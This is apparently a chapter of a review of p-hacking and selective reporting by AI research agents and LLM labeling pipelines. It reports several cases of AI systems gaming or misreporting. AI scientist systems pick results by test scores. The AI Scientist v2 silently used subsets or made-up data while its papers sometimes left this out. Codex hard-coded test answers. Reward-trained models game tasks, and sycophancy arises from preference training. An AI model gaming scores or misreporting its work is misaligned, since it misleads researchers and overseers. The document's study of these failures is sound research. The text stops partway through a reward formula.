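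### A test of result selection in two AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to take a research project from idea to finished paper, usually in machine learning. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for selective reporting.

Choosing a test score after the fact is the machine learning equivalent of choosing a p-value after the fact. Researchers normally split their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to see how well the chosen version does on unfamiliar cases. If they try five versions on the test data and report the best score, that score is too high for the same reason that the largest of five estimates is too large.

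Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. A model had to learn a hidden rule that accepted some sequences of colored shapes and rejected others. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Each system carried out complete research projects on the task. From the logs of each project, the researchers picked five candidate results that ranked in the same order, from best to worst, on training, validation and test scores.
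2. They made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and the other way round.
3. They gave both versions to the component that decides which result to build on or report, and recorded its choice. With 20 projects repeated ten times each, this made 200 trials per version for each system.

A component that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. Neither system's did.

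| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

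When the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it in about half the trials. Agent Laboratory was less consistent but still chose the top candidate more often than any other. Good validation scores with a bad test score can indicate a bug, which partly excuses hesitating over such a candidate. But the opposite pattern, which The AI Scientist v2 preferred, is just as suspicious.

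Both shifts are too large to be due to chance, although the 200 trials cover only 20 distinct projects and so provide less information than 200 distinct projects would. Software design is partly the cause, because both systems pass test scores to the component that makes the choice. A developer could withhold those scores.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much the selection inflates a published score. The inflation depends on the size of the test set. If five equally good candidates are each right 80% of the time, picking the best score adds at most about half a percentage point on average with 10,000 test cases, but could add about 3 points with 200.

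Other parts of the study found no bias toward good results, or found a different kind of bias. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the data so that one would look worse. Agent Laboratory did not favor the measure that looked better. When one particular measure came first in the prompt, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, regardless of which one the data favored. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group of tests when the prompt listed the best earlier score on each test, compared with 18% when the prompt left those scores out. It made these choices before running anything, so it was not responding to its own results.

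The clearest mismatch between a paper and the work behind it was over which data had been used. Luo and colleagues corrupted some of the labels so that no legitimate method should score much above 70% or 80%. The AI Scientist v2 scored higher than that in five of 20 runs, and reached 100% in three of them. It had used a subset of the data or made up its own, and the final paper sometimes left this out.

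Reading the papers alone was little help in finding post hoc selection. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of which had this problem. When given only the paper, the auditor flagged 32% of the affected projects and 25% of the sound ones. When also given the logs and code, it flagged 67% of the affected projects and 27% of the sound ones.

The two systems are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the reversed-score test on current agents. Later work has mostly addressed other questions. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the quality of complete computer science papers that Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code produced with little guidance. In the closest later experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues reran an agent on random subsets of its data. This measured selection directly and in a newer model, but in statistical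 analysis of simulated trials rather than in machine-learning research.

### 651 automated economics papers

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) produces economics papers in bulk. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab because most policies are never rigorously evaluated, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An End to End AI Pipeline for Policy Evaluation Papers* (2026). According to a summary of the project's methodology page, Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code generates ideas, fetches real data from public sources, writes and runs the analysis in R, drafts the paper and revises it after feedback. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts, audit the code and judge the results, and no model evaluates its own work.

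Each paper then enters a tournament against research from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A Gemini model compares two papers without being told which one AI wrote, then compares them again in the opposite order in case it favors whichever comes first. TrueSkill, a system for rating game players, converts the results into ratings. According to *Scott's Mixtape*, the AI papers were winning between 4.7% and 7.6% of their matches in early 2026.

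This arrangement could encourage post hoc hypothesizing if the judge prefers papers whose predictions come true. A win rate can't show whether this happens. The code audit guards against errors, but code that correctly produces the final tables may not include the analyses that the agent dropped.

Cunningham looked for p-hacking in these papers. Claude Code collected all 651 papers then available, and Cunningham sent them to an OpenAI model for analysis, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026), an extract from the post. Most used difference-in-differences designs, and they named their estimands explicitly.

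The p-hacking test used *t*-statistics, which in large samples work like Z statistics and have the same threshold of about 1.96. Cunningham calculated the *t*-statistics from the numbers printed in the papers' tables and found a spike at 2, just past the threshold. The spike looked like the pile-up that small adjustments to an analysis can leave, and the post of March 27, 2026 reported it as evidence of p-hacking.

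Three days later Cunningham retracted the claim, after a reader's question led to the real cause, rounding. If a table prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, their ratio is exactly 2. But the unrounded estimate could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 and the unrounded standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true *t*-statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 5. When the printed numbers are this small, many different results produce the same few whole-number ratios, including 2. After Cunningham dropped the values of exactly 2, the bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no excess at the threshold.

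Rounding had already produced the same false sign of p-hacking in human-written papers. *Methods Matter*, a comment by Kranz and Pütz (2022) on a study of p-hacking in economics journals, adjusted that study's data for rounding. The evidence of p-hacking at the 0.05 threshold then disappeared for studies using difference-in-differences, the design most APE papers use.

The test statistics from the 651 papers contain no good evidence of p-hacking, but they are also poor evidence against it. Switching between hypotheses, or keeping the smallest p-value from a batch, doesn't produce a cluster of test statistics just above the significance threshold. The results also depend on which test statistics are collected. Simonsohn (2015) argued in *Falsely Reassuring* that, in human research, charts of every p-value in a literature make p-hacking look rarer than it is, partly because nobody had a reason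 to hack most of those p-values.

The dilution can be severe. Suppose one in twenty of the collected statistics is a paper's main result, and p-hacking has left three times as many main results just above the threshold as just below it. If the other nineteen are split evenly between the two sides, the ratio for the whole collection would be only about 1.05. A better test would use only main results, with unrounded figures, which APE's code should be able to regenerate. Counting the hypotheses that each agent considered before writing its introduction would be better still.

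Cunningham's impression of the papers was fairly favorable. A post copied on Personal Learnings describes them as cautiously worded and honest about their findings. That judgment comes from reading the finished papers, where a hypothesis written after the results is hardest to detect.

### Formulaic papers from a health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the data. Suchak, Spick and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used it to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found that an average of four such papers were published each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 were published in 2024 by early October.

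This format makes it easy to choose hypotheses by their results. A survey with 300 measured factors and 50 conditions has 15,000 possible pairs of factor and condition. If none were truly related, about 750 would still be significant at the 0.05 threshold, and each could be written up with a plausible introduction and a full set of robustness checks. In practice, many pairs are related for uninteresting reasons, such as age or income affecting both, so significant results are even easier to find. Spick and colleagues also found papers that used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, which they took as a possible sign of data dredging and of hypotheses formed after the results were known.

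The increase suggests AI use but does not prove it. The surge came after the release of ChatGPT, and a language model can easily fill in a template like this one. But paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced articles, were using templates before then. Ready-made code for downloading and cleaning the survey data would also speed up production, and authors copy formats that journals have accepted. The publication counts also don't show whether any particular author tried other pairs first, because collective p-hacking by hundreds of authors could produce the same false findings.

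### What a direct test would look like

Almost no one has directly measured post hoc hypothesizing by AI agents. Luo and colleagues measured which result a system prefers, Cunningham counted test statistics, and Spick and colleagues counted papers. Gunsilius and colleagues came closer, but they invited the agent in the prompt to present its finding as exploratory. None of these studies reports how often an agent claims to have predicted a result that it first found in the data.

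An experimenter could measure this without relying on the agent's account of itself. Take the mathematics-course data and make two versions. In version A, chance has given women a large gain and men none, and in version B the sexes are swapped. Everything else stays the same, including the prompt, which asks for a complete paper. Run the agent many times on each version and record which group the introduction predicts will benefit. The measure is

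*D* = P(predicts women | version A) − P(predicts women | version B)

where P is the share of runs. An agent that took its hypothesis from theory or earlier research would predict the same thing in both versions, so *D* would be about zero. If it predicted women in 70% of the runs on version A and 10% of those on version B, *D* would be 0.6, and at least 60% of the runs on version A would owe their prediction to the data.

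Readers who don't know which version a paper came from would also have to code how it presents the hypothesis. A paper that openly presents its hypothesis as a pattern noticed in the data and offered for future testing is exploratory and shouldn't count. The session logs would provide a second check by showing whether the hypothesis first appears before or after the output that supports it. Logs alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can form an expectation without writing it down.

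Researchers could add a group of runs in which the agent must write its hypothesis to a locked file before it opens the data. Comparing that file with the finished introduction would show whether the agent keeps a failed prediction, reports that it changed its mind, or replaces the prediction without saying so. Gao and Xiao paid about $3 for a typical run, so 200 runs in each of the three groups would cost about $1,800.

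## Choosing the model and prompt that label the data

In most of the experiments so far, the analyst received a finished dataset. But many studies start with text that must first be turned into data. To find out whether opposition politicians give more hostile speeches than ministers, a researcher must label each speech as hostile or friendly before running any test. Researchers used to pay people to do this, and now they often prompt a language model instead. The model, the prompt wording, the temperature setting and the output format, such as one word or a score from 1 to 10, then become analytic choices.

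### Five sarcastic speeches

Suppose the researcher has 100 opposition speeches and 100 speeches by ministers. With the prompt "Is this speech hostile?", the model labels 40 opposition speeches and 28 ministers' speeches as hostile, a difference of 12 percentage points with a p-value of 0.07. With a second prompt, which adds that sarcasm counts as hostility, the model also labels five sarcastic speeches as hostile, four by the opposition and one by a minister. The counts are now 44 and 29, and the p-value is 0.03.

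Both prompts are defensible, and they agree on 97.5% of the speeches. Checking them against human labels would do little to show which is better, because the two prompts would typically differ on only one or two speeches in a random sample of 50. The human labelers would also have to decide whether sarcasm is hostile.

Four models, three prompts, two temperatures and two output formats give 48 possible sets of labels. With 720 ways to analyze each set, as in the mathematics course example, there are 34,560 possible results. An AI analyst can write a new prompt, relabel the texts and rerun the test within one session, and may report only the last prompt.

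Published papers often leave out details of how they used a language model to label data. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers in leading social science journals that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 separate tasks. Only four papers reported how they turned the model's replies into labels or numbers, and for eight tasks the researchers reported no check of the labels. In eight papers, researchers had refined their prompts by trial and error, comparing the output with reference data such as human labels. That is reasonable if they were aiming for accuracy, but researchers can use the same process to get a significant result.

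### Errors that differ between groups

Labeling errors don't always distort a comparison. Let *D* be the true difference between two groups in the share of hostile speeches, and let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the amounts by which the model overstates that share in each group. The estimated difference is then, on average,

*D* + (*e*₁ − *e*₀)

A model that overstates hostility by 10 points for both the opposition and ministers still gives the correct difference between the two groups. But if it overstates hostility by 10 points for the opposition and only 4 for ministers, the error adds 6 points to the difference.

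*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) showed by simulation that these group differences can matter more than accuracy. Yang and Wang generated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect (true coefficient 1.0) and gave the records to three simulated labelers.

| Labeler's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
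| Mostly missed side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeler gave the result closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but their results were wrong in opposite directions, so a researcher could choose between them on accuracy without knowing which way the result would move.

The choice of model also changes results on real data. Yang and Wang had eight models score essays from a randomized trial of a literacy program, in which human scores had given an effect size of 0.44. All eight sets of model scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a second study, human labels had shown that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in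 bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

### How much the model and the wording matter

Rewording a prompt can change the labels substantially, even when the new wording is meant to ask the same question. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, reworded a prompt in several ways intended to preserve its meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the model Mistral labeled between 37.1% and 53.9% of a set of texts as opposing abortion, depending on the prompt, compared with a true share of 67.5%.

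Labeling more texts doesn't help with this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the sources of error in an average label. Leaving out the ways they interact, the variance is

σ²_text / *N* + σ²_prompt / *V* + σ²_model / *M*

where *N* is the number of texts, *V* the number of prompts and *M* the number of models. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the first term. A researcher with one prompt and one model can shrink that term by adding texts, but the other two stay the same size, so the interval becomes narrower without becoming more trustworthy. When Messing had three models rate the safety of chatbot replies, differences between the models accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Averaging over three prompts and three models would cut the standard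 error by about half, at nine times the cost.

Some of this error would cancel out when groups are compared, since a model that is stricter with every text is stricter with both groups. That may be one reason some findings hold up well. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a study that found that politicians from left-leaning German parties use more language of warmth and cooperation. They tried 960 combinations of labeling method, sample and statistical model, 288 of which used prompted language models. Most estimates had the same direction as the original finding, although their size depended on the model.

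They also found that one language model, Teuken, gave no usable answer for more than half the texts, and that these failures were spread unevenly across the parties. Dropping the failed texts therefore acts as an unplanned exclusion rule that affects some parties more than others, and a published paper could easily hide this.

### Wrong conclusions by accident and by design

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labeling choices lead to wrong conclusions. They gave 18 models 37 labeling tasks from published datasets, with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels, then with each set of model labels.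 They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a significant difference where the human labels didn't, failed to produce one where the human labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish risk from feasibility. Risk is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable combination of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, and it applies to an honest researcher who settles on a single setup. Feasibility is whether at least one available combination gives a particular wrong conclusion, which matters to someone searching for that conclusion.

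| Source of labels | False difference, where human labels show none | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is half the sum of the other three columns. By this measure, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about one time in three. Random labels contain no information, so an analysis that uses them misses almost every real difference but rarely finds a false one. The language models produced false differences three times as often as random labels did, which helps explain their overall risk and suggests that their errors differed between the groups.

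Deliberately choosing a model and prompt to get a wrong result was much easier than these rates suggest. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Someone searching through the combinations could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. Searching only the seven best models, a choice a reviewer would probably accept, still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

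The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some tasks involving political ideology, and it was highest when the p-value was close to 0.05. Giving the model examples or a more detailed prompt made little difference after accounting for accuracy.

These figures measure error against the human result, which comes from a sample and can itself be wrong. They also count near-ties, such as p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, as errors. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labelers disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than usual. The models are old and newer ones may do better, but within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk only from 37% to 32%.

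### What human labels can correct

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample and ignore the model. Baumann and colleagues found that with 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%. Adding model labels for all the remaining texts raised it to 30% or more. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. Using human labels to pick the most accurate model lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

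Other methods use the human sample to estimate the model's errors and subtract them. In design-based supervised learning, the researcher picks each text for human labeling with a known probability π. In its simplest form, the method replaces the model's label for each of those texts with

model label + (human label − model label) / π

and keeps the model's label for the rest. This is correct on average, however biased the model is. But suppose π is 0.1 and the model labels a friendly speech as hostile (1 instead of 0). The corrected value is 1 − 10, or −9. A few such values can swing the estimate widely, so the standard error grows and real differences become harder to detect. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections of this kind brought false positives down to or near 5%, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with leaving the mixed labels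 uncorrected.

A correction also doesn't stop a researcher from running the corrected analysis with each of 18 models and reporting the best one.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, called adjusting prompts until they give the expected result "PARKing", for "prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes". They recommended avoiding language models for most data analysis, and preregistering the prompts when researchers do use them. In a new experiment, preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. But if the data, such as speeches, are already public and the model is already available, the researcher can try fifty prompts in private, preregister the one that gave the expected result, and then run the study as if for the first time. Anyone who repeats the analysis will probably get the same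 result, because the researcher chose the prompt that produces it.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed making the model the part that doesn't exist yet:

1. The researcher settles the prompt, settings and statistical test using current models.
2. The researcher preregisters all of these, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
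3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it and reports the result.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unusable answers, and it should cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. AI writing tools were not yet widely available, so the correct share was taken to be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have been lower about half the time. They ran 20 models from four companies with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. They counted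 a combination as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

Thomas and colleagues then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released. The hacks failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). They also followed their own procedure, preregistering on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. In a separate simulation with real differences in calories, testing the next model detected those differences about as often as retesting the same model.

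The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks because the 53% bar is so low. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would reach it about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations (24%) reached it, but only two reached 59%, the level needed for a one-sided p-value below 0.05 with 100 pairs. Hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time, close to the overall rate of 24%. A hack on one model therefore barely predicted a hack on the next, as expected if most hacks were due to chance. The procedure did remove the advantage of selecting them, but this test doesn't establish how well it would block a prompt that strongly biases many models in the same direction.

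The reviews are a better example of a real bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of them as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it read them in batches of ten. Two of the three batch formats had also worked as hacks on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, so preregistering either one at that point would not have prevented a false finding. A researcher who chose only one company's models might benefit from such similarities between models. The procedure still blocked at least half of the hacks within each company, though some of these groups were very small.

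A researcher could also preregister many prompts separately and publish only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues note that registries have some defenses against this, such as blocking near-duplicate entries. Waiting for a newer model without preregistering would offer little protection, because at least one hack worked on four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues' registration.

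The procedure also reuses the same texts. As with robustness checks on the same people, a chance pattern in the speeches themselves would probably reappear with the next model, and a more accurate model would reproduce it more reliably. Guarding against such patterns requires new texts, such as speeches that politicians give after the registration date.

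## Whether significance-seeking is a form of reward hacking

An AI analyst can search through specifications, hypotheses, models or prompts until it gets a significant result. The experiments described so far show when agents do this, but not why. One possible explanation is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measured target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. For example, a coding agent might pass its tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

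### From true findings to small p-values

The argument that p-hacking is the same kind of failure has four steps:

1. People value research for its true findings, but reviewers and readers can't see whether a finding is true when they judge a paper.
2. They can see whether it is statistically significant, so they use significance as a stand-in.
3. Rewards for significance give analysts a reason to produce it, and a search through specifications is cheaper than a real discovery.
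4. If nobody checks for the search, significant results become common whether or not the effects are real, and significance loses most of its connection with truth.

A rough calculation shows how much searching through many analyses weakens a significant result as evidence. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With one analysis fixed in advance, a significant result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't (80% against 5%). The combined search that Simmons and colleagues simulated gave false positives 61% of the time. Even if that search detected every real effect, a significant result would be only 1.6 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't (100% against 61%).

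This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The parts of the argument line up with a standard case of reward hacking:

| Element | Coding agent | AI analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Software that works | True findings |
| Measured target | Passing the tests | A p-value below 0.05 |
| Exploit | Storing the tests' expected answers | Trying specifications and reporting one that is significant |
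| Weak check | The tests cover only a few inputs | Readers see only the reported specification |
| Source of the score | A test program | Often none |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. In an ordinary session, no program scores the analyst's p-value, so a tendency to seek significance would have to come from the user's request or the model's training.

Whether significance-seeking counts as reward hacking depends on whether reward hacking is a property of the evaluator or of the agent's intentions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats it as a property of the evaluator. By that standard, a journal that accepts only significant results sets a target that anyone can hack, and people did so long before AI. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites Smaldino and McElreath's argument that incentives spread bad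 science by a kind of natural selection. This can happen without deliberate cheating, as long as careless methods produce more publications. Significance-seeking by a research system as a whole is therefore a good match for reward hacking, but it is harder to show that an individual agent pursues significance.

### Obeying a user and pursuing a proxy

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming only if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation.

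Much of the p-hacking in earlier experiments does not meet the first condition for reward hacking. When a persona told agents to get a supportive result by whatever means, an agent that searched for an analysis that produced one was doing what its user wanted. This is harmful compliance, and the remedy is for the agent to refuse or to disclose the search.

The case where an agent was asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" more closely resembles reward hacking. The finding was meant to motivate a study, which would be wasted if the finding were false. An agent that picked a chance result therefore satisfied the wording of the request but defeated its purpose.

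Neutral prompts are the best test of whether models seek significance regardless of what the user wants, and they provide little evidence that models do. The models in Liu's forecasting experiment usually reported a null result when there was nothing to predict, and few neutral runs on the immigration data supported the hypothesis, although nobody knows the true answer there. An agent that sought significance should have found it more often. The models' error rates in Liu's experiment, which reached 44%, are still too high for a careful analyst, but a low standard of evidence could produce them without any preference for one answer.

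An explanation therefore needs to cover only why some agents move toward significant results when a prompt gives them a reason to, not a general tendency to seek significance. Three causes are plausible, and they could act together.

### Imitation of the published literature

Language models learn from human text, including a research literature in which significant results are overrepresented and authors treat p = 0.05 as the boundary between finding something and finding nothing. A model could learn by imitation to report mostly significant results and to treat 0.05 the same way.

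McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) found direct evidence for the second habit in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. They gave 12 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models questions that human researchers had got wrong. In one, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to say which drug would give a new patient the better chance of recovery. They varied the p-value between versions of the question and asked each version 100 times.

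If there are no earlier studies, as the question assumes, the probability that drug A is better is approximately 1 − *p*/2. That is 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051, so the answer should be the same. Every version of ChatGPT and most of the other models were less likely to choose drug A once the p-value rose above 0.05. Some models even changed their answers to a descriptive question about which of two groups in the study had lived longer on average, although the prompt gave both averages.

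Reminding the models that conclusions shouldn't depend only on a threshold did not help, and may have made their answers worse. Claude 3 Haiku answered the drug question well until it received the reminder. ChatGPT 4o also brought up statistical significance when the question contained no p-value. McShane and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from human writing. That explanation fits these results, but they did not test it by varying the training data.

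The researchers tested these 12 versions in August and September 2024 and later added only OpenAI's o3 Mini, released in January 2025, so the study doesn't establish how current models behave. It also shows threshold thinking rather than significance-seeking. A model that treats a p-value of 0.051 as no evidence will report some null results too confidently. Threshold thinking explains why an agent that seeks a positive result would aim for 0.05, but not why it would seek one. If imitation alone made models seek positive results, they should also do so under neutral prompts, but the evidence that they do is weak.

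### Sycophancy learned from human approval

After learning from text, most chat models go through preference training. People compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes the resulting sycophancy as reward hacking because the score was meant to measure helpfulness.

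Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases agreement. A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose a share *a* of a model's draft conclusions agree with a user's false belief, and the reward model scores each of these Δ points higher than a draft that corrects the user. If β is the strength of the training, the share that agrees afterwards is

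*a*e^(βΔ) / (*a*e^(βΔ) + 1 − *a*)

If the starting agreement rate *a* is 30% and βΔ is 1, agreement rises to 54%. If the reward model favors corrections by the same amount, agreement falls to 14%. With βΔ still at 1, a starting rate of 1% rises only to 2.7%, so a model that almost always gives the same answer is hard to shift. In data analysis, a course director's hopes should therefore have more influence when the first p-value is 0.08 than when it is 0.6.

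Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether publicly available reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake or responses that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per question. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

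This is good evidence that preference training can produce sycophancy, but correction scored higher on most of the questions, and the questions had short factual answers. An AI analyst can agree less visibly by choosing a defensible estimate that suits the user. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) classify selective evidence as sycophantic behavior. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 studied models that openly gave way on a checkable claim, while 16 covered the category that includes selective evidence on matters of opinion or interpretation.

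In a rival account, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models treat a user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight, and that seeking approval isn't the main mechanism. The researchers added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly. The models adopted the claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

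The private-grader result is evidence against the idea that the model flatters only when the user is watching. It doesn't rule out preference training as the origin, because a habit learned from approval could persist when the user isn't watching. The two accounts suggest different remedies. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 adopted them 21% and 27% of the time, respectively. A model that ignores its user may also ignore good evidence, and an AI analyst needs to accept a researcher's correction about how the data were collected.

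### From sycophancy to gaming a task

If sycophancy and p-hacking had a common cause, training against one might reduce the other. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which models trained to seek approval in simple interactions went on to obtain reward in more strategic ways. Standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this. The experiment shows that approval-seeking can develop into more strategic behavior, but it does not show that ordinary preference training causes this.

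In more recent work, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad zeroed out 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported factual sycophancy in each of two small models. The models then agreed less with users' false beliefs, but they also accepted fewer useful corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the change also reduced excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their opinions. If these forms of sycophancy don't reliably share a mechanism, there is little reason to assume that any of them shares one with a search through specifications.

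### Direct optimization of a score

A process that scores results can also lead directly to gaming. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex work without supervision to improve a program that identifies which verses of the Quran appear in a speech transcript. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour and was told to keep a change only if it lowered the error score. The final error score averaged 0.078 for Claude Code and 0.007 for Codex.

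Codex earned its score partly by memorizing answers. Its finished programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers copied in as answers to particular test cases, while Claude Code's contained none. The memorization disappeared after the researchers added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. They made all four changes at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. On the hidden data, Codex's programs had a lower average error in finding and splitting verses than Claude Code's (0.085 against 0.121), so an inability to solve the problem doesn't explain why Codex had exploited the score.

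Both agents had the same instructions, which told them to lower the score, so even here it is hard to distinguish following instructions from gaming the score. But only one agent memorized answers.

Training a model against a score can leave it with a lasting tendency to game tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and an automatic check rewards success. In eight test settings, the later models gamed the task 32–170% more often. In one setting, a task file was empty and the model could earn credit by inventing an answer, much as agents filled in published numbers when a study's data were missing. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*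 (2026), models that learned to cheat on one task during training also cheated on other programming tasks, though less often on harder ones.

None of these experiments rewarded a low p-value. They make direct optimization a credible cause of significance-seeking wherever someone rewards significant results, for example by having an agent revise a paper until an AI judge that favors positive findings ranks it highly. They don't show that direct optimization explains significance-seeking in today's general-purpose agents, whose training rewards are mostly unpublished.

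### Fisher-R1 and a reward for the right p-value

A better reward might teach models sound statistics rather than gaming. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to test hypotheses. Each training task supplied a question and a simulated dataset but not the statistical method. The datasets included cases with no effect, a borderline effect and a medium effect. The models were trained first on 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then with reinforcement learning.

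The reward compares the agent's p-value with the one that a standard method gives on the same data. It first converts both to Z statistics, *z* for the agent and *z** for the answer key, each capped at 5. For a complete analysis with readable code and a final answer, the reward is

0.9 × e^(−|*z* − *z**|) + 0.1 × *c*

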